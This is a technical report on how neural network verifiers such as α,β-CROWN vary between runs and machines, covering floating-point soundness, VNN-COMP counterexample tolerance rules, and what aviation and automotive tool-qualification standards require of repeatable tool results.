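*SoundnessBench* (2024) ran α,β-CROWN with five different seeds on two small convolutional networks. The benchmark contains properties with planted counterexamples that attacks have difficulty finding. On the first network, every verdict was the same for all five seeds. One of the verifier's two modes wrongly verified all the properties with planted counterexamples, while the other wrongly verified 75% of them and timed out on the rest. A bug caused the wrong verdicts, and the developers of auto_LiRPA have since fixed it with the benchmark's help.

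On the second network, the share of planted violations that α,β-CROWN found ranged from 55.6% to 66.7%, probably five and six out of nine. *SoundnessBench* attributes this variation to the attack's random starting points. The network's ordinary properties timed out with every seed. These results suggest that most verdicts are stable, but they come from small networks and from runs that deliberately varied the seed, so they don't isolate the effect of timing.

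The VNN-COMP results include an unplanned rerun of some earlier α,β-CROWN queries. Challenging Certified Training contributed 60 queries to the competition, ten per network, chosen by their earlier running times. Each ten consisted of seven that α,β-CROWN had solved and three that had timed out. If the competition numbers the queries in that order, as the pattern of results suggests, α,β-CROWN failed on 6 of the 42 it had solved before and solved 2 of the 18 earlier timeouts. However, the competition allowed an average of 360 seconds per query instead of 1,000, and the hardware and settings probably differed too. Both newly solved queries were violations that α,β-CROWN found in under 30 seconds, so a change in the attack is a more likely explanation than extra speed.

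None of these studies reruns α,β-CROWN with the same seed, settings, machine and time limit to count how many verdicts change. Competition repositories and issue trackers may contain such reruns.

### An experiment that would measure the frequency

The experiment needs two sets of queries. The first is a random sample from a benchmark, which gives the overall frequency. The second is a sample of queries that took between half and twice the time limit in a trial run, which provides enough cases near the limit to estimate s. The networks must stay fixed, because *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds that certified robustness varies greatly between networks that differ only in their training seed.

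Each run should start in a new process and continue well beyond the limit under study, for example to 3,000 seconds instead of 1,000. Anyone can then use the finishing times to calculate the verdict for every shorter limit without further runs. This works only if the verifier doesn't adapt its strategy to the limit, so any stage that normally receives a share of the total time needs a fixed allowance instead. Running the queries in a different order each time, on different days, prevents the same ones from always running on a hot GPU.

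*Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026), a paper on generating text faster with language models, offers a useful design even though it has nothing to do with proofs. It separates five repetitions with the same seed from runs with different seeds. With a fixed seed, the program's decisions didn't vary at all, and the measured speedup had a standard deviation below 0.009. Applied to a verifier, the comparison could have four groups:

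- the same seed on an otherwise idle machine;
- the same seed while other programs are running;
- the same seed with the verifier's deterministic mode switched on;
- different seeds on an idle machine.

Experimenters should record the number of subproblems processed in every run, as well as the time and verdict. If two runs process the same number but one takes longer, the machine was probably slower. If the numbers differ, the search took a different path.

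*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) used a similar approach for a verifier with a randomised search order, running it five times independently on every problem and comparing the results with those of a deterministic version. Five runs may be enough to compare average speed but are too few to rule out rare changes of verdict.

Suppose a query gives the same verdict in n independent runs, and let q be the probability that a run gives a different one. The chance of seeing no change is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so q is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 identical verdicts, the bound is 1%. After five, the exact bound is 45%, which is too high to rule out frequent changes.

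Running a 1,000-second query 300 times takes about 83 hours on one GPU, so testing 60 such queries would take about 5,000 hours. Running each query in a large random sample twice takes much less GPU time. If 3,000 independent pairs show no disagreement, the disagreement rate for queries of that kind is below about 0.1%. But most of the sampled queries may finish in seconds, so one could infer little from that rate about a particular query near the limit.

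### Limits in counted work

The verifier can stop after a fixed amount of work, such as 200,000 subproblems, instead of a fixed time. Suppose a proof needs 190,000 subproblems. A GPU that processes 200 per second finishes in 950 seconds, and a machine that is 10% slower takes about 1,056 seconds. The slower run would exceed a time limit of 1,000 seconds, but both runs stay within the subproblem limit and return "verified".

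Limiting CPU time partly solves this problem. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), a benchmark for software verifiers, gave each tool two CPU cores, 6 gigabytes of memory and 900 seconds of total CPU time per task. The time a program spends waiting for a core doesn't count toward such a limit. But the same work can still take more or less CPU time when the clock frequency changes or programs compete for memory, and CPU time doesn't measure the work a GPU does.

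| Type of limit | Can machine load change the verdict? | Can start-up time change it? | Can a different search path change it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed seconds | Yes | Yes, unless the clock starts later | Yes |
| CPU seconds | Yes, but less | Yes, unless the clock starts later | Yes |
| Subproblems or iterations | No | No | Yes |

α,β-CROWN already counts part of its work. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reproduces settings from the developers' files with 20 optimisation steps for the β parameters and a batch size of 512 for one network and 1,024 for another. Its authors changed only the time-out. The number of steps per batch is therefore independent of the machine's speed, but the number of batches isn't, because the search as a whole stops after a set number of seconds. For the integer programs that α,β-CROWN passes to Gurobi, that solver offers a limit in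 its own units of work as an alternative to seconds.

A limit on the number of subproblems doesn't remove the variation that comes from rounding. If two runs split different neurons, one may need 190,000 subproblems and the other 210,000, so only the first finishes within a limit of 200,000. The model above still applies, with subproblems in place of seconds, but s now reflects only differences in the search and is zero if the computation is fully deterministic.

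A limit on the number of subproblems also needs a precise definition. A verifier that checks its count only between batches can exceed the limit by almost a whole batch, so the batch size affects where it stops. A subproblem with 50 optimisation steps takes more work than one with 20, so subproblem counts are a poor basis for comparing different tools. A competition that rents its machines by the hour needs to control elapsed time regardless.

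Users can still keep a limit in seconds to stop runs that would otherwise never end. They can set it to several times the expected duration and record "stopped by the clock" separately from "reached the work limit". Only the second outcome should recur on a slower machine, if the computation follows the same path.

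## Verdicts that hold on one machine and fail on another

If one run returns "verified" and another reaches its time limit and returns "unknown", both answers are true. Two runs can also finish in time and disagree because the network computes slightly different outputs on different machines. Replaying the counterexample on another machine shows whether a "violated" verdict still holds there. A "verified" verdict is much harder to check because it has no single input to replay.

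### How a tolerance changed the 2025 ranking

At VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexamples broke a property on the machine that found them but not on the machine that checked them. The organisers had not seen this in earlier years, so *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives two sets of scores. One accepts a counterexample only if it breaks the property exactly when replayed. The other also accepts near misses of up to 10⁻⁶. These are the results for the main track:

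| Tool | Score without tolerance | Score with tolerance | Wrong results without tolerance | Wrong results with tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

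With the tolerance, nnenum overtakes NNV for fifth place, but the official ranking uses the scores without it. nnenum's own results didn't change. Its score rose by 0.5 because the competition divides each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points, and some other tool had lost points. α,β-CROWN scored 1600 with the tolerance, the maximum for 16 benchmarks, so it was best or tied for best on every one.

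Each tool is credited with the same number of "sat" answers in both sets of results. For each tool, the number of "unsat" answers fell by exactly as much as the number of wrong results rose. NNV's "unsat" answers, for example, fell from 747 to 728, while its wrong results rose from 0 to 19. The tolerance therefore mattered because it let one tool's counterexample refute another tool's proof. Each refuted "unsat" lowered a tool's score by 160 points before scaling, because the tool lost the 10 points for a correct answer and received a 150-point penalty.

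SobolBox gave 382 of the 433 refuted answers, as expected for a tool that answers "unsat" from samples alone. The other 51 came from four tools, and several tools may have been refuted on the same query. We can't tell from these totals how many of the 51 were false. If a counterexample misses by less than 10⁻⁶, the violation may be real but hidden by rounding on the checking machine, or the property may hold and the tool may have been penalized for a correct proof.

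### Why a tolerance can make both answers correct

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the margin

F(x) = 1.0000004 − x.

The lowest margin in the region is 0.0000004, at x = 1, so the property holds and a tool that answers "verified" is correct. Suppose a second tool makes a small arithmetic error, computes a margin just below zero at x = 1, and answers "violated", submitting that input as a counterexample. With an output tolerance of 0.000001, any margin up to that value counts as a violation, so the second tool's answer is also correct.

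A tolerance on the input region can have the same effect. At x = 1.0000008 the margin really is negative, but this input lies 0.0000008 outside the region. A checker that ignores such small differences would accept it as a counterexample. In both cases, the first tool solved the original problem, while the second tool's tolerance changed it to an easier one that has a counterexample.

### The 2026 rule

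For the 2026 competition, the organisers treated the input and the output differently. Ladner and colleagues describe the check, which works as follows:

1. The organisers compare the submitted input with the original input constraints, without any tolerance.
2. They run the network on that input with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, a program that executes ONNX files, on a CPU. They ignore the output that the tool itself reported.
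3. If the new output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns 10 points and refutes any "unsat" answer to the same query.
4. If the output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample goes into a separate class called "correct with tolerance". It also earns 10 points, but it can't be used against another tool's "unsat".
5. Any other counterexample counts as incorrect.

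In the example above, the rule rejects x = 1.0000008 and puts x = 1 into the tolerance class, provided the reference run computes the margin accurately. For x = 1, both tools then get 10 points for opposite answers. The rule leaves the contradiction unresolved, but it keeps the tool with the proof from being penalized and marks the counterexample as doubtful.

The output tolerance is 100 times wider than in 2025. A property whose lowest margin is 0.00005 holds, yet a tool can earn full points for reporting a violation. This may be a reasonable way to avoid penalizing tools for rounding, but anyone who reuses competition results as evidence should separate violations accepted only within the tolerance from confirmed ones.

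The strict check on inputs can also reject a candidate because of rounding. Suppose the region for one pixel starts at 0.7. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 0.69999999, just outside the region. A tool that moves its candidates back to the edge of the region in 32-bit arithmetic could submit this value, and a checker that reads 0.7 more precisely would reject it.

Fixing the software makes the check repeatable, but the result still depends on the chosen setup. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output is not the network's exact output. The reference run uses the CPU of whichever machine type the team chose, so two teams may check the same counterexample on different CPUs. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule "cannot provide an implementation-independent notion of validity" for inputs very close to the boundary.

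The 2026 results list one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN in the main track, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. Incorrect results include missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers, so the counts don't measure the effect of rounding.

### What a "verified" verdict is about

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the proof behind a "verified" verdict may not apply to what another machine computes, even if the verifier rounds all its bounds outward.

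They distinguish two functions. The first, f(x), is the network in exact arithmetic. The second, r(x), is the network as deployed in a particular environment, which includes the number format, the hardware, the libraries and the order of operations. If the order can change from run to run, r(x) is the set of all outputs that could occur. After subtracting the scores so that a safe output is never negative, the two verification problems are:

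- exact: f(x) ≥ 0 for every real x in the region;
- deployed: every value in r(x) is at least 0, for every x in the region that the number format can store.

The exact property can hold when the deployed one fails, and vice versa. If the exact margin stays positive but drops to 10⁻⁹ at some input, rounding can push the deployed margin below zero. The exact margin might also be negative only in a gap between two neighbouring floating-point numbers. No stored input falls in that gap, so the deployed network may never violate the property.

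A verifier can be sound for the exact network, sound for the deployed network, both, or neither. Szász and colleagues prove that the usual methods for achieving exact soundness don't guarantee deployed soundness. Their proofs use a network that only adds up a list of fixed numbers, and a verifier that encloses the sum in an interval using outward rounding.

Proposition 6.1 says when this works. The interval always contains the exact sum, whatever order the verifier uses. It also reaches low enough to cover every possible deployed sum if the verifier adds in the order that gives the lowest deployed sum, and high enough if it uses the order that gives the highest. The proof checks one addition at a time. If the deployed values x and y are at least as large as their lower limits x_l and y_l, then

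(x_l + y_l, rounded down) ≤ (x + y, rounded in any way),

and the same argument works for the upper limits. Repeating it for each addition shows that the interval contains the deployed result for that order.

If the deployed network may add in any order, there are always some numbers, and some order for the verifier, for which the verifier's interval misses a possible deployed result (Proposition 6.2). In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, a verifier that computes (1 + 1) + 2²⁴ gets an interval containing only 2²⁴ + 2, while a deployed network that computes (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 gets 2²⁴.

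Choosing a sensible order for the verifier doesn't solve this. Adding the largest numbers first doesn't always give the lowest sum. With 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25, it gives 2²⁴ + 6, while adding the small ones first gives 2²⁴ + 4. Trying every order is impractical for long sums, because even ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways, counting a + b and b + a as the same. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest or highest result is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method is known for solving every case.

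The result also applies to α,β-CROWN's method. For a plain sum, bound propagation produces a formula that adds up the inputs, and the verifier has to evaluate that formula in some order. Even a version of CROWN that rounded outward would therefore have the same problem.

### One network at two batch sizes

Szász and colleagues altered a handwritten-digit classifier to test whether verifiers miss such differences in practice. Each altered network works normally in some environments and misclassifies almost everything in others. The behavior of three of them, called Order1, Order2 and Order3, depends on the order of addition, and each is harder for a verifier to detect than the one before. The behavior of two others depends on the precision.

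The table shows how Order1 and Order2 behaved in two libraries, PyTorch and Flux, with batches of one and ten images. Their accuracy was always either 98.11% ("normal") or 0.11% ("fails"). Order3 worked normally in all eight environments. All tests ran on one computer with an AMD Ryzen 7 processor and an RTX 4080 SUPER GPU.

| Library and hardware | Order1, batch of 1 | Order1, batch of 10 | Order2, batch of 1 | Order2, batch of 10 |
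| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch, CPU | fails | fails | normal | normal |
| PyTorch, GPU | fails | normal | normal | normal |
| Flux, CPU | normal | fails | normal | normal |
| Flux, GPU | fails | normal | fails | normal |

In PyTorch on the GPU, Order1 misclassifies almost every digit when it receives one picture at a time, but classifies 98.11% correctly when it receives ten at a time. The effect reverses in Flux on the CPU. The weights, the pictures and the computer are the same in each comparison. A verdict about such a network means little unless it specifies the batch size. Of the two networks that respond to precision, one has 0.11% accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic and 98.11% in 64-bit, and the other has the reverse.

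Szász and colleagues then ran several verifiers on the first 100 test pictures, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. For the original network, the complete verifiers all reported that 97 of the 100 pictures were robust. β-CROWN gave the same results in 32-bit on a CPU, 64-bit on a CPU, and 64-bit on a GPU.

| Network | Pictures β-CROWN reported as robust | Environments with the bad behaviour |
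| --- | --- | --- |
| Order1 | 0 | 5 of 8 |
| Order2 | 97 | 1 of 8 |
| Order3 | 97 | 0 of 8 |
| Precision | 97 | The precision that β-CROWN was not using |

If a verdict has to hold in every environment, the correct number of verified images is zero for all these networks. β-CROWN reported zero only for Order1, where its own bounds happened to cover the bad output. With Order2, an engineer could verify 97 images, deploy the network in Flux on a GPU with a batch size of one, and find that it misclassifies nearly everything.

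According to Szász and colleagues, α,β-CROWN's implementation does not account for numerical errors in its arithmetic at all, which is consistent with its having no setting for directed rounding. But outward rounding would not have been enough, since MIPVerify rounds its interval bounds outward and also missed Order2. DeepPoly and DeepZ, whose developers claim soundness under floating-point arithmetic, detected Order2 but missed Order3 and the precision network. They may have detected Order2 by luck, because they use wider intervals and possibly a different order of addition.

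These results show that a "verified" verdict can fail after deployment, but not that this is common. Szász and colleagues deliberately built the networks to fail, and note that anyone inspecting the weights would easily notice the changes. There is no reason to expect an ordinary trained network to react so strongly to a last-digit difference. They also tested only one small base network and 100 pictures.

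The case against the verifiers is weakest for Order3, because none of the eight environments triggered its bad behaviour. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still report the behaviour, since it is very hard to list every order a complex system might use. But if an engineer knows that the deployed system never uses the harmful order, the verdict "verified" is correct for that system.

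If the deployed network always adds in one known order, that order gives both the lowest and the highest possible result, and Proposition 6.1 guarantees that the interval covers it. The verifier must then use the same order and account for the same precision and rounding. The verifier's deterministic mode is not enough, because it only fixes the order of the verifier's own sums, which may differ from the network's order. Backward bound propagation combines the weights of several layers before it reaches the input, so its sums don't correspond one to one with the network's, and it would need extra terms for the rounding in each layer.

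Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as integers with a fixed scale, is another option. Szász and colleagues suggest it because its rounding error has a known limit. Integer sums also give the same result in any order unless they overflow.

### Subtracting the error of the deployed network

Cordeiro and colleagues see two acceptable ways to close this gap. Researchers can either verify the program that actually runs or prove that a guarantee about the idealised network carries over to that program. Murray's 2026 work takes the second approach and begins by showing that the gap exists in networks that nobody has tampered with.

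Murray tested a certifier (a program that calculates guarantees of robustness) whose code had been formally verified. It computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors. The tests used three classifiers that the certifier's developers had trained for robustness on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. For all three, Murray found pairs of inputs that the network classified differently although the certifier guaranteed they would get the same class. The only arithmetic that could have caused this was the rounding in the deployed network.

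In 32-bit arithmetic, the permitted changes in these examples were far too small to matter for recognising pictures, but in 16-bit formats they were large enough to matter. The inputs also came from a search along the boundary between two classes, so they provide little evidence of how often a guarantee for an ordinary test picture is false.

The certifier uses a simple condition. Let m be the margin at the original picture, ε the size of the permitted change, measured as ordinary Euclidean distance, and L a limit on how fast the margin can change. In exact arithmetic, the picture is robust if m − Lε > 0. Murray's corrected condition is

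m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where m is now the margin the machine computes. E₁ limits the rounding error at the original picture, and E₂ limits it at every other picture in the region. For example, if m = 0.30, Lε = 0.28 and E₁ + E₂ = 0.03, the exact condition holds by 0.02, but the corrected one fails by 0.01.

The error limits grow from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies the previous limit by roughly the most that the layer can stretch its input, then adds the rounding error from its own sums. A deep network with large weights can therefore have a large limit even though each sum is accurate.

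The corrected condition rejected all the false guarantees that Murray had constructed. On the standard test sets of 10,000 pictures each, its cost in 32-bit arithmetic varied widely:

| Pictures | Certified in exact arithmetic | Certified with rounding included | Average increase in the required margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 4% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 9% |
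| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 109% |

The drop for CIFAR-10 means that the worst-case error limit is too large to prove the guarantees for 27% of the pictures, though those guarantees may still be true. Murray reduces the loss by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic on the original picture and measuring the actual difference, which replaces most of E₁. With this refinement, the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that are both correctly classified and certified still falls from 35.95% to 25.57%. E₂ can't be measured this way because it has to cover infinitely many pictures. In float16, a 16-bit format, the error limits are so large that the method certifies no test pictures.

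Worst-case limits of this kind also work when the order of addition is unknown. In a sum of n numbers, each number passes through at most n − 1 additions, so the same limit holds for every order. For example, the exact sum of 2²⁴ and nine ones is 2²⁴ + 9, but adding the ones to 2²⁴ one at a time in 32-bit arithmetic gives 2²⁴, an error of 9. The worst-case limit for these ten numbers is about 9.000005, just above that error. A verifier doesn't have to find the worst order if its margin exceeds the largest error that any order could cause.

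This works only if each operation rounds in the standard way. Murray excludes fused operations, special GPU kernels and hardware that replaces very small numbers with zero. Tensor cores, which cut off low bits before adding, would need their own error bounds. The theory also covers only fully connected ReLU networks, so it doesn't yet apply to the vision transformers in the ship query.

"Floating-point soundness" can refer to two different guarantees. Murray notes that PyRAT's guarantee covers the network in exact arithmetic, and the tool ensures that its own rounding doesn't invalidate the proof. ERAN's claimed guarantee, which includes its DeepPoly and DeepZ verifiers, covers the network as executed in floating point. Tests by Szász and colleagues show that this guarantee doesn't extend to every order of operations and every precision.

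### Which changed verdicts are serious

Suppose two runs of the same query return different verdicts. The table ranks the possibilities from least to most serious.

| Changed verdict | Can both be true? | First thing to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified and unknown | Yes | Why the second run stopped, and how far the first run's bounds were above zero |
| Violated and unknown | Yes | Whether the counterexample breaks the property when replayed |
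| Verified and violated, with a counterexample that fails only in floating point | Yes, for different functions | Whether it breaks the property on the deployed system |
| Verified and violated, with a counterexample that holds in exact arithmetic | No | What made the verifier accept a false property |

A change between "verified" and "unknown" is the least harmful kind because it can happen without an error in either run. The "verified" result needs rechecking only if some of its bounds were barely above zero.

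"Violated" and "unknown" don't contradict each other either, but this mismatch has worse consequences. If the counterexample is genuine, the network has a fault that an engineer who saw only the "unknown" result would not know about.

When one run returns "verified" and the other "violated", the engineer should evaluate the counterexample twice: once without rounding and once on the system that will run the network. A ReLU network only adds, multiplies and compares, and its stored weights are all fractions, so a program that computes with fractions can find the exact margin F. For networks with smooth activation functions, high-precision arithmetic with outward rounding will nearly always determine the sign of F.

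| Exact F | F on the deployed system | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Positive | The input is a counterexample only on the machine that found it |
| Positive | Zero or negative | The exact property may hold, but the deployed network breaks it |
| Zero or negative | Positive | "Verified" is false for the exact network, although this input causes no failure on the deployed system |
| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | "Verified" is false for both |

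In the first two rows, the verifier may have worked correctly. The failure in the second row is real on that system, so it is still a reason to reject the network for that system, but it is not a reason to doubt the verifier's proofs about other properties in exact arithmetic.

In the last two rows, the verifier accepted a false statement, either because of a bug or because rounding made an invalid bound look positive. The same problem could have affected other queries for which nobody found a counterexample. An engineer should therefore not rely on any "verified" verdict from that version and configuration until someone finds the cause.

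## What certification rules ask about repeatable tool results

Certification authorities approve products such as aircraft and cars, not verifiers, but their rules apply to a verifier when a developer wants to use its results as evidence that a product is safe. In aviation, a tool must be "deterministic" if nobody separately checks its results. Regulators, researchers and tool makers disagree about whether such a tool must give identical output on every run or only correct output.

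### When a tool needs qualification

Developers of aircraft software follow DO-178, a document from the US standards organisation RTCA. Version B appeared in 1992 and version C in 2011. DO-178 lists objectives developers must meet, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements. If a tool takes over some of this work and nobody checks its output, the developer must qualify the tool, which means showing that it provides at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

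In Order 8110.49, the US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA (2003), gave three questions for deciding whether a tool needs qualification:

- Can the tool insert an error into the aircraft's software, or fail to detect one that is already there?
- Will its output go unconfirmed by any other verification activity?
- Does it eliminate, reduce or automate work that DO-178B requires?

The tool needs qualification only if all three answers are yes. For a neural network verifier, the answers depend on the verdict. An engineer can confirm a "violated" verdict by running the network on the counterexample, so the second answer is no. If a "verified" verdict replaces testing and nothing else confirms it, all three answers are yes. The determinism rule therefore matters mainly for "verified" verdicts.

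Checking a tool's output often takes less effort than qualifying the tool. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, written for the FAA, notes that developers have little incentive to qualify a tool that produces code when verifying the code is much easier. A qualification also covers only one project, so developers would have to qualify α,β-CROWN again for each new aircraft project.

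Proof tools can already earn credit in this system. RTCA published DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, together with DO-178C. In an example from the slides *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools*, a model checker (a program that searches a model's possible states for violations) proves properties of a flight guidance system, such as "exactly one mode active". But such tools have rarely been qualified, according to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*.

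### Two readings of "deterministic"

Under DO-178B, developers may qualify only deterministic tools, meaning tools that produce "the same output for the same input data" when run in the same environment. Kornecki points out that this definition does not depend on how a tool generates its output. A verifier's threads could finish in any order and its search could take a different path each time, as long as the output stayed the same. But the definition doesn't specify whether the output is the verdict alone or the whole log with every bound.

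The FAA considered the literal reading of "deterministic", in which the same apparent input always leads to exactly the same output, "often too restrictive". It preferred to call a tool deterministic if "all possible variations of the output from some given input are correct". Its example is a tool that stores diagrams in internal tables and converts them into another form of output. The order of the table entries affects the output, and the user can't control that order. The literal reading would exclude this tool, but the broader one might allow it because someone can still establish that each version of the output is correct.

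The broader reading applies only if the variation does not harm the intended use of the output and the developer presents the case for the output's correctness. The FAA also ruled out this reading for any tool that affects the final executable program on the aircraft. The generation of that program must meet the literal reading.

The broader reading should be available for a verifier that only reads a finished network file, because such a verifier has no effect on the executable. This is less clear if developers also use the verifier's bounds during training, as in some methods for training robust networks, because the bounds then influence the weights that go onto the aircraft.

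Showing that every possible output of a verifier is correct means showing that the tool is sound, including its rounding. This is hard to show for α,β-CROWN, which appears not to round its bounds outward. The literal reading does not test soundness. SobolBox's unsound answers would satisfy it if every bit repeated, although the tool would still have to meet the other qualification requirements.

### What DO-178C and DO-330 kept

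Under DO-178C, three criteria and the importance of the aircraft software determine a tool's qualification level, or TQL, according to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*. The standard no longer divides tools into those that help develop software and those that help verify it. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, explains that the detailed requirements for each level moved to a separate document, DO-330.

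Determinism remained a requirement after this move. The Forum for Aeronautical Software is a user group of RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Its paper *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) lists the minimum planning information for a tool at TQL-5, the least demanding level. One item is anything that may affect the qualification process, including "means to ensure the determinism of the tool", with a reference to section 2.0 of DO-330. The paper has no regulatory force, but it shows that users of the standard still expect a plan to address determinism.

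The FAA's broader reading is weaker now because developers can't cite Order 8110.49, *Software Approval Guidelines*, as current policy. The agency cancelled the order on 29 March 2018. It had deleted chapters 5 to 16, including the chapter on tools, and gave the removal of duplication as a reason. This suggests that the FAA was tidying up its guidance rather than changing its position on determinism.

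The safest course is to agree on an interpretation before running the verifier. DO-178 provides a place for this in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which the developer submits to the authority. The plan could state that the verifier's output is the verdict and that bounds may vary, and explain why any variation leaves the verdict correct. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, applicants should satisfy the applicable objectives of both DO-178C and DO-330, so a European project needs the same discussion.

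### Recording a run and changing the tool

The FAA's 2003 order also required the developer to describe the tool's functions, operating system and any specialised hardware, including processors, and to keep a qualified tool under configuration management. Every later change required an impact analysis.

For a verifier, the GPU model and library versions belong in this description. Cankaya found that some CUDA upgrades change results and others leave them identical. The version numbers don't show which upgrades change results, so for an impact analysis the developer would have to rerun stored queries and compare the results.

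The configuration file needs similar care, because the order called for additional verification if a developer later used features that the original qualification didn't cover. Switching the verifier from its own branch and bound to mixed-integer programming would probably count as using a new feature. A larger batch size is harder to classify, because it may cause the GPU to use a different kernel even though the user sees no new function.

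DO-178C adds two requirements relevant to disagreements between runs. According to the FAA's comparison with the previous version, developers should assess a tool's known problems and limitations, and they should record discrepancies in verification results and track them as problem reports. A missing allowance for rounding is a known limitation, and a "verified" verdict followed by "violated" is a discrepancy. The rule doesn't specify whether a timeout also counts as a discrepancy, but a developer who deletes the log of a timeout after a successful rerun removes information that a reviewer may need.

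### Cars and industrial equipment

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers confidence in software tools. The slides *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* quote a passage that applies the requirements where "relevant outputs of that tool are not examined or verified". This resembles the second of the FAA's three questions. The quoted condition concerns whether somebody checks the output and doesn't address whether a second run reproduces it.

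A second run can check for errors that occur at random, but not for errors that occur every time. The α,β-CROWN bug that *SoundnessBench* exposed gave the same false verdicts with every seed, so agreement between those runs did not show that the verdicts were correct.

Running two different verifiers is a better check, but its status under the rules is uncertain. The slide deck *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* considers two tools that test the same property of the same model and agree. On a literal reading of ISO 26262 and DO-330, neither tool seems to need qualification, because each one checks the other. The deck puts a question mark after this conclusion and suggests that IEC 61508, the general safety standard for industrial electronic systems, may still require qualification. In aviation, Pothon notes in *Dissimilar tools* that DO-330 mentions using two separately developed tools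 as an alternative method of qualification but doesn't define its effect. Authorities may therefore reach different conclusions about whether the tools need qualification.

Two verifiers can also make the same mistake. If both assume exact real arithmetic, they may both verify a property that fails on the deployed system.

The meaning of "qualification" differs between industries. In aviation, it means obtaining credit for a tool on a particular project. The FAS warns that in IEC 61508 it means a level of quality that a tool must have before anyone uses it. A supplier's statement that a verifier is "qualified" therefore doesn't show that its results meet an aviation authority's requirements.

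None of these general tool rules was written for neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing neural network robustness, EASA has issued guidance on machine learning, and EUROCAE and SAE International have a joint project on machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. A developer who follows any of these three has to check separately what it requires for recording or repeating a run.

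### Three pairs of runs

The readings differ in practice when two runs of the same query disagree in some way. The table applies each reading to three cases. It is an interpretation of the aviation texts, since the documents above contain no ruling by an authority on these cases.

| First and second run | Entire output must match | Verdict must match | Every output must be correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
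| Verified both times, with different bounds | Fails | Passes | Passes if both proofs are valid |
| Verified, then timeout | Fails | Fails | Passes if the proof is valid and nobody counts "unknown" as a pass |
| Verified, then violated | Fails | Fails | Fails if both verdicts concern the same function |

The first case closely resembles the FAA's example of the diagram tool. Bounds of 0.01372841 and 0.01372838 support the same conclusion, and the user doesn't control the difference. However, the bound can become part of the intended use if an engineer subtracts a worst-case rounding error from it. The result then has to stay positive for both values. It easily does with an error of 0.0018, but with an error of 0.0137284, only the first bound would be high enough.

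In the second case, both answers can be true, so whether the variation is harmless depends on how people use the result. If they treat every timeout as a missing proof, a slow run wastes time but creates no false evidence. If they drop timeouts from the statistics, a slower machine can change the reported share of robust inputs, which is harder to call harmless.

DO-178B's definition of a deterministic tool depends on the environment, which is useful only if "environment" means conditions that a developer can record and restore. A developer might argue that the second run's environment was different because another program was using the GPU. But if the environment included the chip's exact load and temperature, no two runs would share one, and nobody could ever show a tool to be nondeterministic.

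Run time also matters more for verifiers than for the code generators that shaped this debate. *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems*, a research report for the FAA, mostly studies code generators. One company told the researchers that it doesn't matter whether generating the code takes a few minutes or an hour, provided the code is right. But if a verifier has a time limit, its speed can determine whether it returns "verified" or "unknown". If the limit were on the number of subproblems instead, speed would not affect the result, as long as the search itself is repeatable.

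The third case is a failure on every reading if both verdicts concern the same function. It also undermines verdicts on other queries. The broader reading requires all possible outputs to be correct, and one contradiction shows that the developer's argument that they all were is wrong.

If a property is verified in exact arithmetic but the deployed network violates it, the proof may still be valid. However, it is no use as evidence, because the aircraft runs the deployed network.

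### Does the output have to match bit for bit?

The research report for the FAA adopts the strict definition, "One input will generate one, and only one, output". It rejects the FAA's broader reading because a mathematical function assigns a single output to each input, so a tool that can return several outputs for the same input isn't computing a function of that input.

The report also describes the most restrictive form of determinism as a one-to-one correspondence, in which different inputs never share an output. Repeatability requires only that the same input always produce the same output. A verifier could never meet the stricter condition if its output is the verdict, because thousands of different queries must share three verdicts. The report itself accepts that a code generator might produce the same code from two different designs.

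The strict position makes sense for code generators because a different output puts different code on the aircraft, whereas a verifier's intermediate bounds are never installed there. Bit-identical results are still useful for regression testing, where engineers rerun old cases after a change and compare the results with stored ones. One vendor in the report relies on such tests to demonstrate determinism. If a verifier normally repeats every bit, any difference shows that something has changed. With a tolerance of 0.000001, a programming error that raises every bound by 0.0000005 can go undetected.

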